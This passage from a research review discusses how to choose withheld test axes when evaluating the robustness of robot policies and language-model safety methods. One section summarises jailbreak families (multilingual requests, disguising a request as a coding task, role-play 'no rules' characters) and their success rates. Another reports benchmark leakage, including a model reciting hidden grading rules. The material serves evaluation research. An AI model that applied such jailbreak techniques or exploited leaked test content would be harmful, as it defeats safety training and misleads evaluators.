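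ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm that occurs even though no part of the vehicle has broken, for instance because a driver-assistance system misreads an unusual scene. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by redesigning the system or restricting its use. They also have to look for hazardous scenarios they don't yet know about, through methods such as long test drives and monitoring after release, until they have evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

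In these terms, a withheld axis is a known scenario, because only the trained system lacks experience of it. A designer who used ISO 21448 as a model would put less effort into choosing axes from a list and more into running the system in varied places and recording failures that fit no existing axis. Those failures could then serve as the withheld test for the next version, as long as nobody adds them to its training data first. This is slower and more expensive than moving a simulated camera, but it is the only approach described here that can reveal an axis nobody had thought of.

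### Choices for language models

For language models, designers most often withhold an attack family, a language, a topic, or a setting such as tool use. The boundaries between these are again a matter of judgement. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) sorted 19 jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to produce output that its safety training should prevent. They grouped MultiJail, which presents harmful requests in various languages, with attacks that disguise a request as a coding task. Another designer might treat language as a separate axis. A team that trained on disguised requests and withheld other languages would then be testing a new axis, whereas under Luo and Han's grouping it would be testing a new technique within a family seen in training.

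Luo and Han's way of choosing attacks has the same risk as difficulty screening for robots, although they did not withhold attacks from any training. They ran the 19 attacks on six models and kept the most effective ones from each group. They excluded one group, in which the attacker asks the model to play a character without rules, because these attacks did worse than plain harmful requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. But their main tests of defences used two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and so left out an attack that had succeeded on those models for 99% and 64% of the harmful goals.

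Language is a convenient axis to withhold because a tester can machine-translate an existing set of harmful requests, although a poor translation may make a dangerous request harmless or meaningless. Topics usually come from lists of forbidden uses, so tests tend to omit harms that aren't on those lists. Tool use changes the form of the output as well as the situation, which is why Nawal and colleagues could train on written refusals and test on tool calls.

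Developers of commercial models decide what goes into the safety training and seldom publish it in full. Outside researchers can choose what to test, but they usually can't confirm that it was absent from training. They can control what is withheld by adding a stage of training themselves, as Nawal's team did, but they then learn about the effect of that stage, not the developer's whole process. Even then, the model's original training on internet text probably included descriptions of many attacks, so researchers can withhold an attack only from the safety training.

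### Fixed, rotating and secret sets

Once designers have a list of axes, they can withhold the same ones every time. ImageNet-C has such a fixed set, and Cui and colleagues published files that specify the perturbation in every test episode, so all teams can run identical tests. Fixed sets take little effort and make results comparable over the years. But developers learn what the test contains. They can obey a rule against training on the test and still prefer methods that happen to resemble it, such as Patch Gaussian.

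In a rotating design, each axis takes a turn at being left out. Let S₋ₖ(k) be the success rate on axis k of a system trained on every axis except k, and let S₀(k) be that of a system with the same amount of ordinary training. The gain on the missing axis is

h(k) = S₋ₖ(k) − S₀(k)

In an invented example, a team withholds each of three axes in turn and finds gains of 12 points for lighting, 9 for instruction wording and 0 for camera angle. The average gain is 7 points, but the zero shows that the method may not help with every kind of variation. With a fixed design, the team would have seen only one of these gains, depending on which axis it withheld.

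Rotating the withheld axis requires training a separate system for each axis. With the seven dimensions of LIBERO-Plus, a team would need eight training runs instead of two, which is a serious expense for large models. Geirhos and colleagues did this on a very small scale when they trained two networks, withholding a different kind of noise from each. Rotation also works badly when some axes are near-duplicates. A fourth kind of blur is an easy test for a system trained on three others, so it is better to withhold whole groups of similar axes in turn.

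An outside body can instead keep the test secret and run it on systems that developers submit. This prevents developers from tuning a method to the test, but they may still know what the test covers. For example, MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps the official prompts of its chatbot-safety benchmark AILuminate private but publishes the hazard categories, so developers know the topics of the questions.

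Even a secret axis is withheld only if the developer has not trained on it, and the outside body would need to inspect the training data to find out. Secrecy also weakens over time, because developers can learn something about the test from each published score. Meanwhile, outsiders have to trust that the hidden conditions are sensible. A rotating design with published training data seems more informative about transfer, while secret tests are better suited to checking a finished product.

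### When the authors of a method choose

Researchers who invent a safety method usually also choose the axes on which they test it. Their stake in the result can bias that choice even if they are honest. They know what their method is good at, and they can easily come to think an axis is badly designed because the method fails on it.

Choosing which axis to report can make an ineffective method look effective. Suppose a method has no effect on any withheld axis, and a team tests the treated and untreated robots 50 times each on an axis where both succeed about half the time. Chance alone gives the measured gain a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the team tries ten such axes and reports only the best, it will on average report a gain of about 15 points.

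The choice of comparison can also favour a method, even without selective reporting. When Xiao and colleagues retrained π₀.₅ on scenarios with one of their combined perturbations, its robustness score rose by 31.8 points on other scenarios with the same combination. Training on the single perturbations of LIBERO-Plus raised it by only 10.9 points. The team presents this as evidence for its way of building training data, which also used fewer training runs than the LIBERO-Plus set contains. But only the team's own method had trained on the tested combination, so the comparison does not show which kind of training would do better on a combination that neither had included.

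Advance registration would help with some of this. A team would publish its axes, severities, number of trials and rules for excluding a condition before it had any results. Readers could then tell if the team reported only the axes with the best results or dropped a troublesome one.

Cui and colleagues did part of this. They fixed every perturbation in advance and wrote down a dated prediction that changes to the control rate would do little harm. They report that this prediction was wrong. A designer who had relied on the same guess might have left that axis out. They also report a pilot in which a model trained on varied camera set-ups did not beat the ordinary model overall. But they ran the pilot before fixing the final list of axes, so they already knew something about how models would behave on some of them.

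Registering axes in advance doesn't prevent a poor choice, because a team can register three easy axes and follow its plan perfectly. To avoid this, a team can let someone else choose the axes, or it can rotate through every axis on a list it did not write. At the least, a team can state why it withheld the axes it did, though practice on this varies a good deal.

| Study | Varied in training | Left out of training and tested | Stated reason |
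|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Any distortions other than those in the test | 15 named image corruptions | Training on them would make networks seem more robust than they are |
| Fei and colleagues | Distractor objects, backgrounds, lighting, cameras, instructions, image noise | New positions of target objects | Automatically generated movements were unreliable |
| Cui and colleagues, main benchmark | The perturbations of Fei's training set, for one of the models | The wrist camera, calibration and other hardware faults | Earlier benchmarks did not cover them |
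| Cui and colleagues, pilot | Camera set-ups | Faults that do not alter the images, such as delayed commands | None given |
| Xiao and colleagues | One combination of four perturbations, in 45 scenarios | Other scenarios with the same combination, so no new axis | To check whether training had corrected the weaknesses found |
| Goel and colleagues | Failure shapes and the original object | Nothing, since the test used the same shapes | None given |

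## When does a withheld axis fail to test anything?

A team can keep an axis out of its training data, test on it honestly, and still learn almost nothing. Before believing a result, a reader should check that:

- the axis was absent from all training, including pretraining and routine alterations of the training data;
- it is not a near copy of a seen axis;
- it lowers the untreated system's score by clearly more than chance would;
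- the task is still possible under the perturbation;
- nobody used scores on the axis to choose the method's settings or to decide when to stop training.

The STRONG-VLA paper reports enough detail to apply most of these checks, and its withheld image test fails two of them.

### A test with almost no headroom

Xie and colleagues sort their 28 types of perturbation into eight families and mark three as evaluation-only. Two of these alter the instruction. *Contextual distractors* add irrelevant text, and *semantic drift* swaps words for near-equivalents, such as "into" for "in". The third, *dynamic artifacts*, adds noise to the camera images and varies it from frame to frame.

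Without any perturbation, the untreated OpenVLA model succeeded in 70.25% of trials. Headroom in the table below is 70.25 minus the untreated score.

| Perturbations (OpenVLA) | Types | Untreated | Treated | Headroom | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, seen | 7 | 47.14% | 68.14% | 23.11 | 21.00 |
| Text, withheld | 5 | 44.85% | 55.80% | 25.40 | 10.95 |
| Images, seen | 12 | 47.04% | 51.25% | 23.21 | 4.21 |
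| Images, withheld | 4 | 68.56% | 68.63% | 1.69 | 0.07 |

The withheld noise lowered the untreated model's score by less than two points overall, so even a perfect method could hardly have improved it. That drop may be due to chance. Every score in the paper's detailed results is a multiple of 0.25, which suggests 400 trials per condition, and a two-point difference can easily arise by chance with that many trials. Under three of the four kinds of withheld noise, the untreated model did slightly better than with clean images. Only salt-and-pepper noise clearly hurt it, lowering success to 56%, and the treated model recovered 6 of the 14 points lost.

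The other two models had no more room to improve. Untreated OpenVLA-OFT averaged 95.6% under the withheld noise against 96.5% without it, and untreated π₀ did better with the noise than without. We therefore can't tell from this test whether STRONG-VLA makes robots robust to new visual perturbations.

The withheld noise is also a near copy of a seen axis. It consists of Gaussian, uniform, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise, all of which appeared in training, and the paper describes the underlying operations as identical. The only difference is that the withheld noise varies over time. But in the paper's formulation, the model picks each action from the current image and the instruction, so it cannot directly detect that the noise has changed since the last frame. This is probably why training raised success under salt-and-pepper noise by 6 points in both the seen and withheld versions.

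More severe noise would have left room to measure improvement. In a separate comparison with other robustness methods, Xie and colleagues used Gaussian noise strong enough to cut untreated OpenVLA to 0.8%. STRONG-VLA reached only 1.0%, while RobustVLA reached 60.9%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. STRONG-VLA was also trained on Gaussian noise, so this comparison isn't evidence about transfer, but it shows how much the mild setting concealed.

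### The withheld text is a better test

The text perturbations seriously degraded OpenVLA's performance, and STRONG-VLA recovered about 43% of that loss, averaged across three types of contextual distractor and two types of semantic drift.

Semantic drift may not have been withheld from training. The paper marks it as evaluation-only, but also describes the last phase of text training as lifting the restrictions on perturbation types and making the model handle "severe semantic drift". The phrase probably refers loosely to heavily garbled instructions, because the drift perturbations themselves are mild. The result holds either way, since the gain on the three distractors alone is 15.3 points, larger than the average for all five types.

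It is harder to judge how new the distractors were. Every instruction in these tests contains the same question, which begins "What action should the robot take to". In one perturbation seen in training, a misleading command comes before that question. In two of the withheld ones, a description of irrelevant objects or of the room comes before it. A model that had learned to ignore text before the question would do better on all three. Those two withheld types account for 42 of the roughly 55 points gained across all nine withheld types. This is still transfer, but it may be limited to extra text in that position. Putting the same descriptions after the question would be a simple test of this.

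STRONG-VLA trains on perturbed data in stages of increasing difficulty and then on clean data. This staged design added about 3 of the 11 points gained on the withheld text, since a model trained on clean and perturbed data mixed together scored 52.70%. The comparison includes no model given the extra training on clean data only, so it can't show whether the rest of the gain came from the perturbations.

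### Why the final level matters too

Reporting only the gain can make a robot sound much more dependable than it is. When the instruction also described irrelevant objects, π₀'s success rate rose from 3.00% to 23.25%, but the treated robot still failed in more than three quarters of trials, compared with 7.5% when nothing was perturbed. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose from 2.25% to 63.50% on the same perturbation.

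Conversely, a model can score high after treatment without having improved. OpenVLA-OFT scored 93.50% both before and after treatment when the instruction said "into" instead of "in".

Xie and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, using OpenVLA-OFT and a single task, placing a cube on a plate. They compare runs where the untreated model failed with runs where the treated model succeeded, under five perturbations that include the withheld dynamic noise. These pairs show that the treated model can succeed, but not how often it does.

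Ten robot trials per condition give only a rough estimate of the success rate. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. If an untreated robot succeeded five times in ten and a treated one eight times, a gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time between two equally good robots. Small robot trials can show that a method breaks down outside simulation, but they are of little use for measuring a gain on a withheld axis.

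### Harmless for the wrong reason

Low headroom usually means that the untreated system performs well despite the change, but it can also mean that the system ignores the input being changed. In the LIBERO-Plus study, rewording the instructions did surprisingly little harm to most models, so Fei and colleagues tried deleting the instruction. They found that OpenVLA-OFT appeared robust to rewording because it wasn't using the instruction. Its success on one group of tasks, the Object suite, hardly changed after the deletion. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

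Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) observed the same kind of behaviour in *LIBERO-PRO*. A robot told to do "xxx" made nearly the same movements as it did for the real instruction, and it reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. A test that leaves the correct behaviour unchanged can't expose this. If varying an axis does no harm, the tester should therefore also change the input in a way that ought to change what the robot does.

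Headroom also helps explain small gains. *StellaVLA* (2026) presents a robot model that receives a structured demonstration of the task along with its instruction. It beat a comparison model by 23.5 points under new camera views. It gained little under new backgrounds and lighting, but both models were already close to the maximum there, so this result is not evidence against the method. It also gained only 0.1 points when the layout of objects changed, but the paper attributes this to the positions in the demonstration no longer matching the scene, which is a real limit of the method.

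A low untreated score counts as headroom only if the perturbation caused it. *NS-VLA* (2026) reports a comparison in which a rival model, VLA-Adapter, solved none of 300 perturbed long tasks. The paper also reports that this copy of VLA-Adapter solved none of the ordinary long tasks, because its training had collapsed. Another copy, trained from a different random starting point, solved 31.2% of the full set of perturbed long tasks, against 47.1% for NS-VLA. Without the score on ordinary tasks, a reader would have mistaken a failed training run for extreme sensitivity to perturbation.

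### Absent from which training?

Researchers who withhold an axis usually control only the last stage of training. OpenVLA, for instance, was trained on more than 970,000 recorded movements from many robots before it was trained on LIBERO. Those recordings presumably come from cameras in many positions, so a moved camera is new to OpenVLA only relative to the LIBERO training.

Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, and there is now direct evidence that test material reaches pretraining. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examines four public base models, which have been pretrained but not yet adapted for use as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the item's complete question and reference answer without having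 been shown either. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the items, including a typo in one of them, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last.

Researchers could run the same check on harmful requests that they intend to withhold. A match would be strong evidence of exposure, but finding no matches would prove little, because a model can learn from text that it does not recite. The check also looks only for particular requests, while withholding an axis means keeping a whole kind of variation out of training. A model trained without a certain coded request may still have been trained on hundreds of others in the same code.

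Pretraining that includes the withheld variation weakens claims about a system's final performance more than claims about how much the method improved it. If the treated and untreated systems start from the same pretrained model, both have had the same exposure, so the difference between them still reflects the method. But researchers cannot conclude that the treated system can handle variation it has never been exposed to, because the method may only have helped it use what it learned in pretraining. One way to investigate is to repeat the experiment without pretraining. *VLAFlow* (2026) similarly compares robot models with and without pretraining on robot data.

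Routine processing is easier to overlook. Many training programs randomly crop, mirror and recolour images by default. A researcher who withholds variation in lighting needs to switch off the recolouring or at least report it.

### Hard or impossible

Scores alone don't show whether a task is impossible or just very hard. The highest difficulty level in LIBERO-Plus, for example, consists of tasks that none of four models solved, so it could include impossible ones. *Leap-VLA* (2026) later reported that a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks solved 53.3% of the tasks at that level, which suggests that most of them are possible.

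A condition may be possible even if many systems fail it, and a single success by any system proves that it is. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a successor to LIBERO-PRO, has 42 types of perturbation, including a fault in how the robot executes its commands. On that fault, 15 of 17 models scored 5% or less, but the other two scored 71.7% and 86.7%. A designer who had tested only the more familiar models might well have removed it as impossible.

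LIBERO-Pro2.0 used human review rather than scores to decide which conditions were valid. Reviewers ran a robot model twice on each of 1,648 perturbed tasks, watched the videos for blocked paths or misplaced objects, and corrected what they found. They went through the whole set six times, which took more than 82 hours of footage. Human review is slow, but it avoids the circularity of using robot models to decide which tests of robot models are fair. Reviewers can still miss problems, since a path can look clear on video but be out of the arm's reach. A successful run by a person controlling the arm would be stronger evidence that the task can be done.

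### Tuning on the withheld axis

Keeping an axis out of the training data isn't enough if the team looks at the test scores while developing its method. Every method has *hyperparameters*, settings such as the learning rate that are chosen by people rather than learned in training. A team that tries 20 combinations of these settings and keeps the one that scores best on the withheld axis has used that axis to build the system.

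The classic demonstration in image recognition is *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which studied methods that train on several *domains*, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and are then tested on a new one. Many earlier papers did not explain how their hyperparameters were chosen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common testbed, DomainBed, and trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters and compared three ways of picking the best one.

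The effect was greatest on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes. Colour helps predict the class, but the relationship between them changes from one domain to another. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method for finding features that work equally well in every training domain.

| How the settings were chosen | Ordinary training | IRM | IRM's lead |
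|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on new images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | −0.2 |
| Best average score when each training domain is left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 2.1 |
| Best score on images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 11.7 |

Every row uses the same method, data and range of settings. A team that tuned on the test domain would have reported a lead of almost 12 points for IRM, while one that tuned on the training domains would have found no lead. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used separate images to choose the settings and to compute the final score, but tuning on the test domain still leaked information about that domain. Similarly, a robotics team that tunes on some camera angles and reports its results on others has not withheld the camera axis.

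Across all seven datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point, however they chose its settings. They concluded that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. They also asked researchers to label any results that depend on the test domain and to limit how often they consult it. They consulted it themselves at most 20 times per method, always at the end of training, so that nobody could stop a run when its test score happened to be high.

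Later work largely accepts this diagnosis but has not solved the problem. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds that tuning on the test domain favours methods with more settings to adjust, which makes it a poor basis for comparing methods. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using the training domains to choose settings, but concedes that this may not be the best approach and calls the choice an open research problem, because scores on familiar conditions can be a bad guide to unfamiliar ones. Choosing settings by leaving out each seen axis in turn can also fail. On Colored MNIST, the equivalent procedure picked networks that did worse than guessing.

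Robotics papers in 2026 differ in whether they use the withheld axes to choose which version of a model to report. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) evaluates its model on LIBERO-Plus after every 10,000 steps of a 60,000-step run and reports the best result, which DomainBed's rules forbid. Its score of 73.1% is 5.2 points above OpenVLA-OFT's. Luck in the test trials probably explains little of this lead, because with 10,030 tasks the best of six equally good versions would score only about half a point too high. But the versions may differ in robustness, in which case the choice among them depends on the withheld axes by an unknown amount. *VLAFlow* avoids the problem by using the version from step 100,000 for both the ordinary and the perturbed tests. *NS-VLA* states that LIBERO-Plus was "held out from training and selection", and more papers could include a short statement like this.

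### How a public benchmark ages

An axis does not stay withheld for long once a well-known benchmark includes it. Developers see where their models fail on the benchmark and collect training data to fix those failures. This is sensible and may well produce better robots, but the next generation of models will have trained on that axis, so their scores on it are no longer much evidence of how they handle changes that nobody prepared for.

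Within about a year, training data had come to cover much of the variation in LIBERO-PRO, which tests robots with altered objects, new positions, reworded instructions and different surroundings. *RageVLA* (Singh, 2026) describes training data in which every object and fixture moves and turns, tasks take place in other environments, and every instruction has paraphrases. The resulting model scores 0.72 on LIBERO-PRO, against 0.53 for the best earlier model of its kind. Most of the improvement is on axes that its training had varied, many of which were new to earlier models when they were tested.

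LIBERO-Plus came with its own training set, so scores on the benchmark differ in whether the model trained on that set. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) trains on the set and tests on the benchmark. *MemoryVLA++* reports both kinds of result, 73.1% without the set and 82.7% with it. The leaderboard in *Leap-VLA* lists models that trained on the set in a separate group, and *LeanWAM* (2026) states that none of the models in its comparison trained on it. When a paper doesn't say, the model's date can help, since a model finished before LIBERO-Plus appeared in October 2025 is unlikely to have trained on its data.

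Benchmarks lose headroom even when nobody trains on them. In the original LIBERO-Plus study, the best model that had not trained on the benchmark's training set scored 69.6% overall. By October 2026, *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 80.0% for a model without such training, and *StellaVLA* had already reported 85.1%. As ordinary models improve, the easier axes can no longer show that a safety method works.

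Adding new axes restores the test until models train on those axes too. The version of OpenVLA-OFT that trained on the LIBERO-Plus set scored 11.6 points higher on LIBERO-Plus than the version that had not, but on the static perturbations of LIBERO-Pro2.0 the two scored 59.2% and 59.3%. LIBERO-Pro2.0 now provides 39,390 training runs with perturbations and withholds eight tasks, so a model that trains on the full release will meet new tasks in the test, but few if any new axes.

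*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs that language models can become familiar with even the hidden parts of a test. In an earlier audit that it describes, 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts stated grading rules that appeared only in a benchmark's hidden tests, while its predecessor's never did. The researchers also repeated a test in which small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks lowered two models' success by 13 and 16 points. Some of that drop may have occurred only because the altered tasks were harder. Still, rewriting a test and running it again is an easy way to check whether models have become familiar with an old benchmark.

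## What have withheld axes shown about robot policies and robot safety methods?

In LIBERO-RIG (October 2026), the most detailed test so far, training a robot model on varied images and instructions made it much better at coping with moved cameras but barely changed its performance under eight hardware faults left out of its training. Cui and colleagues tested nine models on 11 hardware axes at five severities, with 500 episodes per condition. Eight of the models completed all four LIBERO task suites, and their pooled success rate fell from 93.2% with normal hardware to 76.7% at the middle severity and 50.9% at the highest.

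### Faults that cameras can and cannot show

Cui and colleagues distinguish two types of fault. An *observable* fault changes at least one camera image even if the arm and objects don't move. A *latent* fault leaves these images unchanged and affects only the arm's movement or its reported position. One latent fault, action-frame rotation, imitates poor calibration between camera and arm by rotating every commanded movement by 2 to 25 degrees. The first image looks normal, and the fault becomes visible only when the arm goes off course.

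The most useful comparison is between OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, which has the same architecture but was trained further on the LIBERO-Plus perturbations. With normal hardware, they succeed 96.6% and 97.0% of the time, respectively. The scores below are averages over the five severity levels.

| Axis | Type of fault | Varied in OFT-Plus's training | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
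| Scene-camera orientation | observable | yes | 70.1% | 86.7% | 16.6 |
| Scene-camera position | observable | yes | 59.0% | 78.7% | 19.7 |
| Scene-camera field of view | observable | yes | 87.4% | 92.2% | 4.8 |
| Wrist-camera mount | observable | no | 73.0% | 72.3% | −0.7 |
| Position of the robot's base | observable | no | 58.9% | 60.8% | 1.9 |
| Table height | observable | no | 80.3% | 78.5% | −1.8 |
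| Worn or oversized gripper pads | barely observable | no | 87.2% | 87.4% | 0.2 |
| Action-frame rotation | latent | no | 67.3% | 66.3% | −1.0 |
| Commands too strong or too weak | latent | no | 91.0% | 91.1% | 0.1 |
| Rate of the control loop | latent | no | 66.1% | 65.3% | −0.8 |
| Noise in the arm's reported position | latent | no | 96.4% | 96.8% | 0.4 |

The average gain was 13.7 points on the three scene-camera axes and −0.2 points on the other eight. Averaging all 11 gives about 3.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for a mild general improvement. Lack of headroom doesn't explain the result on the other eight, because OpenVLA-OFT lost 24 points to a shifted wrist camera, 29 to action-frame rotation and 38 to a moved base. Only noise in the reported position did too little harm to be a useful test.

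Cui and colleagues conclude that training on altered images does not help with faults that leave the images unchanged. They also conclude, more broadly, that the training helped only on the axes it had varied, and the table supports this. OFT-Plus was hardly any better with a shifted wrist camera, a moved base or a raised table, even though all three change the images.

OFT-Plus also had more training overall than OpenVLA-OFT, which could explain some of its camera gains. This matters less for the withheld axes, where the extra training and the perturbed data together produced almost no gain.

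Some latent faults may be easier to fix outside the model. The models learned to request large movements because the arm they trained on receives 20 commands per second and completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives. At 5 commands per second, the arm completes about 64% of each movement and overshoots, which lowered success by 78 points. In a smaller follow-up at that rate, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 10% of its normal success, but it kept 80% when Cui and colleagues made it observe the scene again at fixed intervals of simulated time, without retraining.

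The pilot model that Cui and colleagues trained on varied camera set-ups showed the same pattern as OFT-Plus. It performed well with moved cameras on two task suites but did not improve on latent faults. Its success rate on the long tasks under normal conditions fell to 69%. A second training mixture brought that rate back up to 85% but lost most of the camera gains.

### Starting poses and a robot hand

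The original LIBERO-Plus study contains one possible case of transfer. Fei and colleagues compared their trained model with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the same four suites. Under new camera views, their model succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the OpenVLA-OFT version. The training set had not varied the arm's starting pose, but when the arm started in an unusual pose, their model still succeeded more often, at 30.3% compared with 21.7%.

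This 8.6-point gain on a withheld axis recovers only about a ninth of the loss, and its size depends on which baseline is used. Another version of OpenVLA-OFT without the extra training scored 31.9% on the same axis. By far the largest gain was on camera views, which the training had varied, although Fei and colleagues describe the training as improving robustness to "unseen environmental variations".

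Extra training can also make a robot more sensitive to its starting pose. *AXIS held-out 20*, a benchmark for adapting robots to new tasks, reports that pretraining on AXIS data raised a model's LIBERO-Plus scores by 4.5 points on camera views and 7.4 on image noise, but lowered its score on starting poses by 30.9. The paper attributes the loss to the pretraining data. It gives few details of the comparison, but a model would likely show such a loss if it came to rely on a starting pose that hardly ever changed.

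Training on much broader variation might work better. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's cube, using an algorithm that varied properties such as the cube's size and friction over wider ranges as the hand improved. OpenAI then tested the real hand under conditions that had not occurred in training, including wearing a rubber glove, having two fingers tied together, and having a plush giraffe nudge the cube. The hand could still make most of its moves, though less well than usual. This was an encouraging early sign of transfer, but OpenAI presented it mainly through demonstrations, so the size of the effect is unclear.

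### How the choice of axis changes the ranking

X-VLA, another model in LIBERO-RIG, is the best of the eight fully tested models on some axes and among the worst on others. Under action-frame rotation, a calibration fault, it succeeded 96.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the next best model. With the scene camera in a new position, it succeeded 29.5% of the time and ranked sixth. A team's view of X-VLA's robustness would therefore depend heavily on whether it withheld only calibration faults or only camera moves.

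The likely reason is the form of its commands. X-VLA outputs absolute positions for the robot's hand, while most of the other models output movements relative to the current position. Suppose the hand must travel a horizontal distance d, and a fault rotates every movement by an angle φ. If the arm completes the rotated movement, its remaining distance from the goal is

2 sin(φ/2) × d

At 25 degrees this is about 0.43d. A controller that still has the goal's coordinates can aim again from the new position, and after three such movements the remaining distance is about 0.08d. A robot that carries out a planned series of relative movements stays 0.43d from the goal until the model looks at the scene again. Cui and colleagues offer a similar explanation only as a hypothesis, because X-VLA also differs from the other models in its training data and in how many steps it plans at a time.

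X-VLA's resistance to calibration faults therefore probably has little to do with the variety of its training. Similarly, in the LIBERO-Plus results, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time under new camera views, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the scene camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. A second camera can make a policy look robust to movement of the first even if the policy has learned nothing general about viewpoints.

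*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 22 perturbations of images, instructions, reported arm position, commands and surroundings. It reports each model's success under a perturbation as a percentage of that model's normal success, so 100% means no loss. Covering 10% to 40% of the image with an opaque shape did the most damage, reducing success to an average of 32.7% of normal. Delaying commands by one to five control steps reduced it to 47.7%, and at the longest delay no model kept more than 44.5%. LIBERO-RIG leaves out delay, so a model's overall score there does not reflect this weakness.

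The models had very different weaknesses. OpenVLA-OFT kept 0.4% of its normal success when the instruction contained irrelevant clauses, while several other models kept more than 60%. Under motion blur, the models kept between 2.3% and 68.6% of their normal success. AVA-VLA did slightly better than CogACT under normal conditions (95.0% against 94.0%) but worse under perturbation (49.7% against 58.3%).

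Axes with the same name can give very different results in two benchmarks. In LIBERO-RIG, noise in the arm's reported position barely reduced success. In LIBERO-MOR, noise in the position of the robot's hand was the second most damaging perturbation and reduced success to 39.1% of its normal level. Chen and colleagues used larger rotation errors, up to 15 degrees compared with 8, but position errors reached 50 millimetres in both benchmarks.

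Where the noise enters may matter more. Cui and colleagues altered only the position reported to the model, so the arm's controller still had the true one. When they instead added 2 centimetres of noise to the controller's estimate, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 96% to 47%. If the noise in LIBERO-MOR also reached the controller, the two results would be compatible. To interpret a claim that a method is robust to "position noise", readers need to know whether the noise reached the controller.

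### Several perturbations at once

A robot in a real kitchen may face a moved camera, dim light and an oddly worded request all at once. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of perturbations, using 2,000 trials per condition. Let s₀ be success without perturbation, s₁ and s₂ success under each perturbation alone, and s₁₂ success under both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

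s₁₂ / s₀ < (s₁ / s₀) × (s₂ / s₀)

For example, if each perturbation alone reduces success to 80% of normal, a negative value means that both together reduce it to less than 64%. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so testing one perturbation at a time made the model look more robust than it was.

In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara followed individual episodes. They fixed 400 combinations of a task, a starting state and a set of perturbations, then ran each one under six perturbations separately (camera, lighting, starting pose, image noise, faulty movement and rewording) and then under all six together.

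For OpenVLA-OFT at the middle severity, the share of starts that passed all six separate tests differed by only 0.25 percentage points from the share that passed the combination. But 13.5% of the starts passed every separate test and failed the combination, while 13.75% failed at least one separate test and passed the combination. The outcome therefore changed for more than a quarter of the starts, but the changes nearly cancelled out in the average. The largest share of changed outcomes for any model was 34.5%.

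The separate tests had some value in predicting whether a model called VLA-JEPA would fail the combined test. At the mildest severity, 75% of its combined-test failures occurred on starts where it had passed all six separate tests. That figure is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's other figures imply that VLA-JEPA passed all six on 88% of starts. If combined-test failures were random, 88% of them would have occurred on those starts. VLA-JEPA failed the combined test on about 11% of the starts where it had passed all six and about 27% of the others.

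Some of the changed outcomes may also come from randomness in how the models choose actions. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the three models that choose actions partly at random and found similar rates of change. This shows that the rates are stable, but not that the same starts fail each time. OpenVLA-OFT is not one of those three, so its result is better evidence that combining perturbations changes which episodes succeed.

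In Sawada and Kasahara's results, OpenVLA-OFT did slightly better under all six perturbations at once than the product of its six separate success rates. This seems to contradict the finding about pairs, but the product is too low a prediction because it counts the model's ordinary failures six times. If a model succeeds 96.7% of the time without perturbations and the perturbations have no effect, the product is still only 82%.

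### Mirrors

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test*, tested five robot policies on eight simulated tasks with mirrors in the scene, a perturbation that suites such as LIBERO-Plus do not include. They placed one or two upright mirrors beside the workspace or gave the tabletop a mirror finish. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded 60.8% to 72.5% of the time. With mirrors, their success rates fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, averaged over the three mirror conditions. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that controlled the robot through software tools, had the smallest drop.

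An upright mirror is also an obstacle, so Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on two policies using non-reflective panels of the same shape. They emphasise that between 50% and 88% of the failures specific to mirrors involved no recorded contact with the mirror or panel. This is good evidence that collisions don't fully explain the failures, but it doesn't show how much of the total loss came from reflections. Readers can calculate that from the paired results.

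| Policy and set-up | No mirror | Plain panel | Mirror | Loss with plain panel (points) | Further loss with mirror (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALL-OSS, one mirror | 67.5% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 41.7 | 4.2 |
| WALL-OSS, two mirrors | 67.5% | 34.2% | 15.0% | 33.3 | 19.2 |
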